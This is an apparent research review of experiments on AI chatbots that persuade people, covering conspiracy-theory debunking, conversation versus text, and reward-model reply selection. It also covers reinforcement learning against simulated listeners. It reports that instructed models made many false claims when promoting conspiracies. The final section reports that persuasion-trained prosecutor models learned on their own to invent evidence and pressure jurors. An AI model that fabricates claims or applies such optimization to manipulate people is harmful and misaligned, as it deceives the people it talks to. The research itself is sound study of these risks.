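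The accuracy instruction cut the effect of promoting conspiracies by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations, the model no longer argued for the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. It still presented true facts misleadingly, for example by omitting context. This experiment reused the previous experiment's preregistered design with a new prompt, but the researchers did not preregister it separately and treat its results as exploratory.

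GPT-5.2, one of the newer models, behaved similarly without the instruction. When the researchers told it to argue for a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief fell by 14 points. The other three newer models usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of the claims they made in support of conspiracy theories were false.

These three newer models also had larger effects than GPT-4o, but the comparison is confounded by differences in reply length and participants. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, roughly twice as many as standard GPT-4o, which may account for some of the difference. They also talked to a separately recruited group that was about ten years younger than the first two samples.

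After the AI had argued for a theory, participants received a correction. The researchers told them that the AI might have given them false information, and a new instance of GPT-4o then rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But participants gave their final rating immediately after the correction, which included a warning from the researchers themselves. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home would seldom receive such a correction.

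### How far did individuals move?

An average change of 12 or 13 points can include people who barely changed their minds and people who changed them completely. In the first of these experiments, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points, while 7% of those who heard arguments for it raised their belief by that much. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues take this as a sign that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds substantially.

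The scale may explain part of the gap. Participants started at about 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who began at 65 could fall by 40 points but rise by at most 35.

The researchers give the example of one participant whose confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behavior rose from 49 to 99, then dropped to 10 after the correction. This single case does not measure a treatment effect.

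They also used machine learning to estimate how the effect varied with people's characteristics. For each kind of person, they estimated the gap between the average result when the AI argued for a theory and when it argued against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, while frequent AI users moved less. These figures are averages over similar people, so they do not show the worst case for any individual.

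### Did people really change their minds?

These experiments rely on participants' reports of their own beliefs. After several minutes with a chatbot that disputes their theory, participants can guess what the researchers hope to see and may lower their ratings to oblige. Random assignment does not remove this problem, known as a *demand effect*, because a control group that talked about cats and dogs doesn't get the same hint.

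The best evidence against this explanation comes from *Just the facts*. Participants whose AI argued without evidence could guess the aim as easily as anyone else, yet their beliefs did not fall. Telling people that the AI aimed to change their minds did not undermine the effect either. The effect's persistence over two months is also evidence against this explanation, although some people may have remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

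Costello, Pelrine and colleagues draw another argument from their fourth experiment, in which participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would probably post in favor of their theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promoting a theory raised belief but had much less effect on posting. The researchers argue that a wish to please them should have affected both belief and posting. This is weaker evidence, since a participant might move a slider to please the researchers but be unwilling to write something that could be embarrassing in public.

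Records of actual behavior would be better evidence than self-reports. Costello and colleagues tried to collect some by offering participants a petition against the conspiracy theory they believed, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the petitions badly. For a person who thought the government was hiding aliens, it wrote a call for more openness about aliens. Other people checked 404 of the petitions, and most raters agreed that the petition opposed the theory in only 49% of cases, so the researchers dropped the measure. Treated participants said they were more likely to unfollow accounts that promote the theory, but this too is self-reported.

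### Who agrees to talk?

The participants were paid volunteers willing to explain their beliefs in writing. The 2024 experiment screened out people who wrote carelessly or incoherently, and Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had used chatbots before. Boissin and colleagues began with 8,274 people, of whom 1,997 finished the study and 955 met all the conditions for the analysis. Even with random assignment, these experiments cannot measure how the conversations would affect people who would never take part.

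Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. If one believer in ten agreed, and their belief fell by 20%, the average reduction among all believers would be 2%. Those who agree may also be easier to persuade. The psychologist Kerem Oktar told Nautilus that information alone should not have a large effect on a belief that serves a purpose in someone's life, and people with such beliefs have more reason to avoid the conversation.

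Distrust of AI could reduce both participation and persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment that led some participants to see the model as politically biased before it tried to correct a misconception. The stronger treatment made participants 0.31 standard deviations less likely to call the model persuasive and 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

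## Does conversation itself persuade, or the information it delivers?

The 2024 conspiracy experiment showed that a debunking conversation worked, but it didn't show which part of the conversation was responsible. The treated group got counterevidence, time to think about their theory, and replies tailored to what they had written, while the control group chatted about something else. This comparison can't rule out that a good article would have worked just as well.

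A treatment like this is *bundled*: several things change at once, and the experiment estimates only their combined effect. Suppose four versions of a message had these effects, in points of belief change:

| | Same facts for everyone | Facts chosen for the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 7 |
| Conversation | 5 | 9 |

Putting the generic facts into a conversation adds 1 point to the effect of the generic text, and tailoring the facts adds 3 points even in a text. Doing both adds 5 points, which is 1 more than the two separate gains combined. If an experiment compared only the tailored conversation with the generic text, it would find the 5-point difference, and readers might credit all of it to conversation.

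### Ways to separate the parts

One approach is to hold the conversation constant and vary the chatbot's goal. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), 811 Americans talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about US support for Ukraine. One version argued for keeping support at its current level, the middle of a seven-point scale. The other discussed the war without trying to change anyone's mind. The persuasive version moved people 0.39 steps closer to the middle than the neutral one did, and the effect was still detectable a month later.

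Both groups discussed the war, so attention to it cannot explain the difference. But the control group's neutral chatbot was instructed to make people more confident in the opinion they already held. If it succeeded, part of the 0.39-step difference came from the control group becoming more entrenched.

To learn whether conversation adds anything to the arguments, researchers need a *matched comparison*, in which some people read the arguments as a text and others get the same arguments in a conversation. A null result would mean that delivery matters little, but adaptation could still be useful. A chatbot may persuade mainly by picking the facts that matter to a particular listener, which it can't do when the design fixes the facts in advance.

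Researchers can also match the conversation and the text on length, but it is hard to match both word count and time. Someone in a ten-minute conversation spends part of it typing and waiting, while someone given a text can read for the full ten minutes or skim it in one.

A *yoked* design solves both problems by giving one person the replies written for another. Ann argues with the chatbot, and Ben reads the replies she received. Both see the same words, but the chatbot was responding only to Ann. If Ann's group moved 9 points and Ben's moved 6, the exchange would account for the 3-point difference.

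How participants are paired in a yoked design affects what the experiment measures. If Ann believes the moon landing was faked and Ben believes the government is hiding aliens, the transcript of Ann's conversation is useless to Ben, and the comparison will make conversation look very powerful. Comparing correct profiles with false ones in microtargeting has the same problem. If both believe the same theory, the transcript lacks only the answers to Ben's own objections. Ben also does no typing, and writing out an argument may itself change how people think about it. None of the experiments described below used a yoked design.

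### The same arguments as an article and as a chat

The largest matched comparison took place just before the 2024 US presidential election. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) studied *prebunking*, which means giving people the case against a false claim before they encounter it. They gave 5,432 registered voters material written by GPT-4o, either as articles or through a chatbot. Some of it rebutted rumors about noncitizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls, while the control group's material covered neutral topics such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumors and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

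The chatbot followed a script in which it introduced each rumor, presented the rebuttal from the matching article, asked for a reaction and answered questions before moving on. It could also draw on facts from a federal election-security agency and on GPT-4o's general knowledge, so its information was close to that in the articles but not identical.

With both formats combined, prebunking lowered agreement with the rumors by 0.32 points, and by 0.20 points when the researchers asked again after the election. Linegar and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would do better than the articles. Their appendix gives the results by format, from a simpler analysis with few adjustments:

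| Outcome, right after the rumors | Articles | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rumors | −0.66 | −0.29 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.02 | +0.20 |

The articles were more than twice as effective as the chatbot against the rumors, though the 95% interval for the difference runs from almost exactly zero to 0.74 points. The chatbot appeared to do more for confidence in the vote count, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

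These comparisons are imprecise because the researchers assigned about 90% of participants to the chatbot, leaving 624 for the articles. Only about 300 people read the articles that rebutted the rumors. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two formats only if that difference was at least about 0.5 points, which is more than the average effect of prebunking. An even split would have reduced this threshold to about 0.35 points. Linegar and colleagues say the design is suited to detecting large differences between formats but not small ones.

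Many people in the chatbot group also had little or no conversation. The survey sent most of the group to a separate chat page, and 31% of the group sent fewer than three messages. If the chatbot had no effect on that 31%, its effect on the others would have been about 0.43 points instead of 0.29, still below the estimate for the articles. For anyone choosing between the two formats, 0.29 is the relevant figure, because losing participants is one of the drawbacks of a conversation.

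### Text, chatbot and human persuader

In a second experiment, on whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants, Walter excluded people who had chosen the middle of the seven-point scale and tried to move everyone else toward it. One group read a list of arguments. Another talked with GPT-4o, which had the same list. Each person in a third group talked with a participant from the opposite side, who could see the list and would earn a dollar for changing their partner's opinion. The paper gives the sample as 838, although the three groups add up to 847.

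Opinions moved toward the middle in all three groups. The movement was largest after the text and smallest after the human conversation, where it was not statistically significant. No two groups differed significantly.

The experiment had no group without a message, so it cannot show how much of this movement was persuasion. Because everyone started at least one step from the middle, careless second answers would tend to land closer to it. Even the paid persuaders ended 0.12 steps closer to the middle than they began, which shows that people can move this way without someone else persuading them. But the persuaders had seen the arguments too, so their movement is not a clean measure of how much answers drift without any persuasion.

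Any drift should affect all the groups, so the comparison between them does not have this weakness. People enjoyed the AI conversation most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but it persuaded them no more than the list did.

Walter suggests that the chatbot argued too much. Its conversations contained a median of five arguments, compared with three in the human ones, and people who heard more arguments from it were persuaded less. But it is at least as likely that the chatbot made more arguments because people resisted persuasion. The number of arguments was not randomly assigned, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

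*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) reports a smaller experiment, conducted entirely in Hebrew. It divided 200 people into four equal groups. Two groups read short paragraphs and two chatted freely on the messaging app Telegram, and in each format the source was a person for one group and a GPT-4 bot for the other. The topics were five policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. The table shows the share of yes-or-no answers that changed.

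| | Read paragraphs | Chatted |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | 18.4% | 19.2% |
| Human | 21.2% | 23.6% |

People who chatted with the bot changed their answers 0.8 percentage points more often than people who read its paragraphs. Havin and Kleinman take the small differences as evidence that the format does not matter, but groups of 50 people are too small to establish that. Based on the published intervals, the true difference between the two bot groups could be about 15 points in either direction. Those intervals are probably too wide, because they match a calculation that counts one answer per person, and each person answered five questions. Even if all five answers were independent, the margin would still be about 7 points.

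This experiment had no group without a message either. Some people give a different answer when asked the same question twice, so part of the 18 to 24% may not be due to persuasion.

### Separating customization from interaction

The two experiments by Argyle's team, on immigration and on teachers' political views in the classroom, come closest to filling the table of four versions at the start of this section, lacking only a conversation without a profile. GPT-4 used the same recorded attributes in the customized text and in its conversations. Comparing the generic text with the customized one isolates the effect of customization, and comparing the customized text with the direct argument isolates that of six turns of interaction, since the profile is held constant.

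GPT-4 wrote a new text for each reader, even when the text was generic, which guards against relying on a single example of each type. To check that the conditions differed in style but not in substance, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize in one sentence the main argument each person received. They converted the summaries into numbers that place similar sentences close together. The full texts from each condition formed separate clusters, but the summaries overlapped. This is good evidence that the arguments were similar across conditions, although one-sentence summaries can't show whether a conversation contained more facts than a text.

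The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 percentage points. Neither the customized text nor the conversations clearly beat the generic text, so the researchers conclude that any benefit from customization or interaction must be much smaller than theories of persuasion suggest.

That threshold is high relative to the effects themselves, which are only 2.5 to 4 points. A much larger study found conversations 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. An advantage of that relative size would be 1 to 2 points here, and the experiments could have missed much of that range. Their result rules out conversation doubling the effect of a text, but not increasing it by 40%.

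Participants also spent only a few seconds to a few minutes on the material, so the result is weak evidence about conversations long enough for someone to raise several objections and get full answers.

### A conversation against a list of facts

Dialogue was clearly more persuasive than text in the experiments on the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Participants described what they thought had really happened, and the analysis covers those who held a conspiratorial view, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment. About half talked with a Gemini model that tried to change their minds. The rest either debated cats and dogs with the model or read 15 facts about the event, with citations to news organizations.

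The table shows how many more points, on a 0–100 scale, participants' belief in their own theory fell in the debunking conversation group than in each of the other groups.

| Event | Compared with an unrelated chat | Compared with the list of facts | 95% interval for the list comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 6.95 | 5.60 | 1.48 to 9.72 |
| Kirk | 7.48 | 6.48 | 3.43 to 9.52 |

Subtracting one column from the other gives the list's effect, which was only about 1.4 points in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. The conversation's advantage was so large partly because the list did so little.

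The list also gave everyone the same 15 facts about the event, whatever they believed about it. Someone convinced that a foreign government was behind the killing would have had to work out which facts counted against that idea. The chatbot argued directly against the person's theory for at least five rounds, which took nearly seven minutes on average. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* therefore compares two messages that differ in several ways at once, and the researchers propose varying the length and the degree of tailoring in future work.

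The list did better on trust in the official explanation, a question closer to its content. After the Kirk killing, the conversation raised this trust by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated chat, but by only 2.2 points compared with the list, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. Plain facts may be enough to make an official account more believable without weakening a person's own theory.

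More people quit the debunking conversation than the other tasks. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the conversation partway through, and nobody left the list. The researchers cautiously counted everyone who left as unchanged. Under a harsher correction for dropouts, the conversation's advantage over the list is no longer certain in the Trump experiment, but it holds in the Kirk experiment, which was larger and preregistered.

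The conversation did about as well after the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, as it did after the Kirk killing. If facts were what persuaded people, it should have done worse after the Trump shooting. The model relied less on evidence and logic than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and spent more of its sentences urging caution about what nobody yet knew, recommending reliable sources and asking people what would change their minds. The two experiments used different versions of Gemini, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that pointing out the lack of evidence for a theory can work when there is little evidence against it.

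### Taking the facts out of the conversation

Experiments can also separate conversation from information by keeping the conversation and removing the information. *Just the facts* did this in one version, which was the only one that failed to reduce belief. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly gave the AI's evidence as the reason, but this is weaker support than the experimental result because people do not always know what changed their minds.

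The same pattern appears in elections. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The models mostly argued politely and offered facts. When the researchers barred a model from using facts, it became much less persuasive, even though it was still conversing with voters and trying to persuade them.

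These results show that most of the effect depends on evidence, but not that evidence alone would produce it, since nobody in these comparisons received evidence without a conversation. The difference between the two versions may also overstate how much facts add. If someone asks for proof and a chatbot forbidden to use facts avoids the question, the person may conclude that no proof exists and find the chatbot's case less convincing.

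People are persuaded by what they accept as evidence, whether or not it is true. When Costello and colleagues allowed models to invent evidence, the models also raised belief in conspiracy theories.

Argyle's motivational interviews are an exception to the pattern. GPT-4 had instructions to ask questions and reflect the participant's answers back without introducing new arguments. This changed opinions on classroom politics but had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. It may have worked on classroom politics and not on conspiracy theories because whether teachers should share their views depends largely on values, and a person may already hold values that support both sides. Whether a government staged an attack is a question of fact, and someone who believes it did is unlikely to find the rebuttal by reflecting on their own views.

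### Do models work out what the listener knows and wants?

A skilled persuader might find out what a person already knows and cares about, then choose what to say. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and desires *theory of mind*. Moore and colleagues tested in February 2026 whether language models persuade this way. The persuader chose which facts about three policy proposals to reveal, aiming to get a target to choose a particular one. Success depended on what the target already knew and which outcomes they valued. Some persuaders received this information at the start, while others had to ask for it or infer it.

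In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts. Language models did very well when they were told what the target knew and valued, but worse than chance when they had to discover it. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. The researchers then replaced the program with people, who played its role in one experiment and gave their real opinions in another. With human targets, the models beat the human persuaders, even when the models had to discover what the target knew and valued.

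The models evidently did not need to understand people to persuade them. They may have relied on clear writing, confidence or the quantity of argument, which work on many people without tailoring. That would explain why customization added so little in Argyle's experiments, and it would mean that the conversations were less adaptive than they looked. A model that asked better questions and used the answers might be more persuasive, but the experiments do not show how much more.

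The election-fraud study *Dialogues on Democracy* likewise found no clear gain from fitting arguments to a listener's values. Its only static comparison was a statement that the claim was wrong, with no supporting facts. The ADL, an organization that fights antisemitism, describes an experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories in which a similar third group was told only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. A comparison like this can show that flatly contradicting people is not enough, but not whether they needed a conversation or only the evidence.

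### What each study held constant

| Study | The same in both groups | Different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linegar and colleagues | Core facts, AI author | Articles or scripted chat | No clear difference; articles ahead on rumors |
| Walter, immigration | List of arguments | Text, AI chat or human chat | No significant difference |
| Argyle and colleagues | Profile, main arguments | One text or six turns | No clear difference |
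| Havin and Kleinman | Questions, type of source | Paragraphs or open chat | No difference found, low precision |
| *Dialogues on Democracy* | Conversation, facts fitted to the claim | Arguments also fitted to values | No significant difference |
| *Just the facts* | Conversation, aim to persuade | Counterevidence or none | No effect without counterevidence |
| Lin and colleagues | Conversation, aim to persuade | Facts allowed or barred | Much weaker without facts |
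| *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* | The event | 15 facts or a tailored conversation | Conversation ahead by 5.6 and 6.5 points |

When researchers presented the same arguments in conversation and as fixed text, conversation had no clear advantage. When they removed the evidence, most of the persuasive effect disappeared. These results suggest that information, rather than conversation, is the main cause. The Trump and Kirk experiments are the hardest to reconcile with this explanation, because the text also contained information but had almost no effect.

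The most likely explanation is that relevance matters more than format. In the matched experiments, the researchers chose the subject, so a prepared text could address it. Believers in a conspiracy theory bring their own version and their own reasons, and a general list may address neither. If this is right, an article written by a model that had read the participant's reasons would work nearly as well as a conversation. Adding such an article to the Trump and Kirk design could test this. If the conversation were still 5 or 6 points more effective, the cause would be the back-and-forth itself, or at least the extra time it takes.

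Differences in precision explain some of the remaining disagreement. The experiments by Argyle, Walter, and Havin and Kleinman are too small to rule out a moderate advantage for conversation. Linegar's result is harder to reconcile with such an advantage, because the estimate for rumors favors the articles. But nearly a third of the people assigned to the chatbot in that experiment hardly used it, and its script left it little room to adapt.

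## What happens when an AI model is trained to persuade?

Nobody had trained the chatbots in the conspiracy and election experiments on data about which replies change people's minds. Researchers at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tried this and measured the results on people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports three experiments with 19 language models and 707 statements about political issues. The total of 76,977 participants counts each person once per experiment, and 42,357 different people took part.

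Participants were adults in the UK. Each answered three questions, on 0–100 scales, about one statement, for example that the country should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They then explained their view in writing, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and answered the questions again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The model had instructions to win support for the statement, to push people who already agreed even further, and not to reveal this aim. Most of the control group talked with a model about an everyday subject such as cats, dogs or working from home.

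The researchers randomly varied which model a participant talked to, whether it had information about them, and which of eight instructions it followed. One instruction was to rely on facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or listen at length before arguing. In the second and third experiments, they also varied whether the model had help from training on earlier conversations.

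### Two ways to learn from earlier conversations

One method was *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model further on chosen examples so that it writes text like them. To choose the examples, the researchers predicted each participant's final opinion from their first opinion, the issue and their personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which participants' final opinions were furthest above the prediction, and trained models on 9,270 of them.

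The other method used a reward model to choose replies:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one into partial conversations, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how far the participant's opinion would move by the end. It also learned to predict the participant's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which helped to keep it from memorizing the data.
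3. In the later experiments, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies whenever a participant wrote something. In the third experiment it drafted 20.
4. The reward model scored every draft, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

Suppose a participant objects that net zero will raise heating bills. One draft reply gives figures on insulation, another tells a story about a family, and a third asks what the participant pays now. If the reward model predicts final opinion changes of 9, 6 and 7 points, the participant sees only the figures on insulation. This selection is repeated at every turn. All the learning is in the reward model, and the chatbot itself is unchanged.

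### What the training added

The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the average effect of a conversation.

| Change | Effect without it | Added by it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply selection, open Llama models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reply selection, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Imitation, open Llama models | 7.3 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 |
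| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |

Reply selection made the Llama models, which anyone can download, about a third more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 to 9 points. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. A persuader can therefore get similar results without a leading company's model or permission.

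Imitation probably failed because a single conversation is poor evidence of what works. Someone whose opinion rises far more than predicted may have heard an excellent argument, be unusually open to persuasion, or have answered carelessly the first time. Picking the top quarter of conversations selects for all three, which is another example of the winner's curse. The reward model also learned from unsuccessful conversations, so it could compare what people had read before large changes in opinion with what they had read before small ones.

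The result for commercial models combines two different estimates. In the second experiment, reply selection changed their effect by −0.08 points, and the reported P-value implies an interval from about −1.0 to 0.8. In the third, which had more than four times as many participants in this comparison, reply selection added 0.80 points. Reply selection probably makes commercial models slightly more persuasive.

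The companies' own changes to their models could matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI had changed the training that follows the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text, but the researchers could not see how. Size mattered less. Across all the models, using ten times as much computing power in that initial stage was associated with an increase of 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among commercial models alone, the researchers found no reliable relationship between computing power and persuasiveness.

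### Why selection gains little from similar drafts

As with choosing an advertisement, the expected gain over a random draft is:

r × T × c(n)

Here T is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, r is the correlation between their predicted and true effects, and c(n) is the same multiplier as before, 1.63 for 12 drafts. If T is 1 point and r is 0.4, selecting one of 12 drafts gains about 0.65 points. If the drafts vary half as much, the gain falls to 0.33 points, and increasing the number of drafts to 20 raises it only to 0.37. When every draft makes the same case in slightly different words, selection gains almost nothing, even with a perfect reward model.

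Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is one reason the gain was small with commercial models, whose training may make their replies more consistent. Poorer predictions could also explain the small gain. The reward model was not trained on conversations with GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, so r may have been lower for them.

The design also limited how much the drafts could differ. Each conversation used one instruction throughout, so the reward model could choose between two stories, for example, but not between a story and a set of statistics. The researchers therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what reply selection can achieve.

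### Conversation, personal data and time

Some participants read a 200-word text instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's text moved opinions by 6.1 points, and conversation with the model moved them by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the text moved opinions by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.60. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these advantages as 41% and 52%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. Conversation had a clear advantage by either figure, and the estimates are much more precise than those from the smaller experiments. But the comparison was not matched, because a nine-minute conversation has room for many more arguments than a 200-word text.

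The 0.43-point gain from personal data has an interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The researchers gave the data to the chatbot in its instructions, used them in fine-tuning, or gave them to the reward model, and none of these methods produced a gain of more than a point. The data included the participant's first rating and their own explanation of it, which should be more useful than age or party. But a chatbot without the data could learn a person's reasons during the conversation, so the small gain may only mean that knowing them a few minutes earlier does not help much.

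One month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so an effect of 9 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4. By contrast, the effect of the conspiracy conversations had not detectably faded after two months. This may be because people soon hear the other side of a political issue again, while few meet a new argument for their conspiracy theory. The follow-up did not include reply selection, which came later, so nobody knows whether its effects last longer or fade faster.

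### More claims, fewer of them true

Of the eight instructions, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. It made conversations 27% more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, while the next-best instruction added 1.37 points. Appealing to moral values and listening at length before arguing both did significantly worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. People may respond differently when another person uses these methods, since they may see a machine as less empathetic.

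The researchers used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the differences in persuasion between all the conditions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

This is weaker evidence than a direct experiment on the number of claims would provide. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but an instruction to use evidence also changes a conversation's tone and structure. The correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions was 0.77, but the interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight instructions to compare.

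The number of claims also seems to explain little of the gain from reply selection. With the Llama models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must have selected for something else as well, perhaps claims that were more relevant to what the participant had just said.

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with internet search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (correlation 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The share was lower when the most persuasive models were told to use facts.

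| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

A model that must produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of facts it can state correctly. Other changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. Reply selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points with the Llama models, and the share was 12.5 points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for its predecessor. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make the models measurably more persuasive.

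False claims may be a side effect of making many claims, or they may themselves persuade people. To test this, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, and persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones. Both results favor the side-effect explanation, but the first test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose so little.

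Making up claims probably matters more when the facts are all on one side. Most policy questions have real evidence for both positions, so a persuader can make a good case without lying. There is seldom real evidence for a conspiracy theory, which may be why GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories much less effectively when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues required it to be accurate.

### The strongest combination

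Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, instruction, training and use of personal data. They used machine learning to predict the effect of each combination, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. To guard against the winner's curse, they predicted each conversation's effect with a model fitted to other conversations.

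| | Average conversation | Predicted strongest 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion change, everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Opinion change, people who first disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16% | 30% |

These effects are large for a single conversation on a political issue. But the researchers chose the combinations by their average effect, so the figures do not measure the most that any one person could be persuaded.

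The search was also narrow because the system chose one reply at a time and did not plan a sequence of questions and arguments. The reward model predicted the person's final opinion, so it could favor a question that would help persuade them later. But it had learned from conversations in which replies were not selected, so it predicted the outcome as if later replies would not be selected either. The researchers could have collected conversations with selected replies, retrained the reward model on them and repeated the process, as is common in other uses of reinforcement learning, but they did only one round.

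No conversation lasted longer than ten turns, and the models date from May 2025 or earlier. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested newer models on people, but only instructed them to persuade, without training them to do so or selecting among their replies.

### Training against a simulated listener

A second round of training on people would require tens of thousands of new conversations. Several teams have avoided this by using a *surrogate listener*, a model that simulates the person being persuaded. They can then train the persuader with reinforcement learning, using scores that depend on how the listener responds.

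A score given only at the end of a conversation does not show which reply helped. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, address this by measuring the simulated listener's response after every turn. The listener is a language model with a hidden profile, such as a strong dislike of being pressured. After each of its replies, the researchers make a temporary copy of the conversation and put three questions to the copy, including whether it is more open to the proposal than before. They read the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no", and then discard the copy. For each question, the persuader's score is:

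½ × [(yes − no) now − (yes − no) one turn earlier]

If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and that of "no" falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the score is ½ × [0.1 − (−0.5)] = 0.3. The reply that produced the change receives the average score over the three questions as its reward. A separate reward at the end depends on whether the listener accepts the proposal and on how another model rates the persuader's strategy.

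Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters in this way and tested it on a simulated listener, not real people, in 120 new scenarios about subjects such as health care and personal finance. The listener fully accepted the model's proposal in 52.5% of the scenarios, compared with 35.8% for a model trained only on the rewards at the end and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no such training. The trained model began about 80% of its conversations with an open question about the listener's concerns and moved on to concrete plans later.

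Simulated listeners tend to resemble one another, while people differ in how they respond to evidence. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, build this variety in with formulas from psychology and economics. Their listeners act as the court in criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One formula is:

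odds of guilt after = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. When α and β are both 1, the listener follows Bayes' rule, the standard for rational updating. If the odds start out even and the evidence has a strength of 4, a rational listener puts the probability of guilt at 80%. A listener with β = 0.5 underreacts and puts it at 67%, and one with β = 2 overreacts and puts it at 94%. A listener with α below 1 gives too little weight to what they believed before.

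Cheng and colleagues trained three small models to act as prosecutors. Models that practiced on a mixture of listeners changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more, on average, than models that practiced only on rational ones. They were also more persuasive when the listener was GPT-5-mini. The only human participants checked the labels that described the evidence. The researchers also compared simulated judges with verdicts in 56,623 historical cases. For the stronger language models, listeners based on the formula matched those verdicts more often than listeners based on a written description of a judge. This is evidence that the simulations resemble real judges in some respects, but not that the trained prosecutors would persuade real judges.

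### How training encourages fabrication

The same court cases are useful for studying honesty because each comes with a fixed list of evidence, so any evidence not on the list must be invented. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a small model plays the prosecutor and a larger one plays the juror. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and its reward is almost entirely the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

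With a stubborn juror, whose belief began at 10%, training raised the average increase from 49 to 86 percentage points for one prosecutor model and from 37 to 86 for another. The highest possible increase was 90. The number of invented claims also rose, from about one per case to more than six. The prosecutor misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror to change its answer, although nobody had told it to do any of this. The reward depended only on the juror's belief, so invented evidence was rewarded as much as real evidence that had the same effect.

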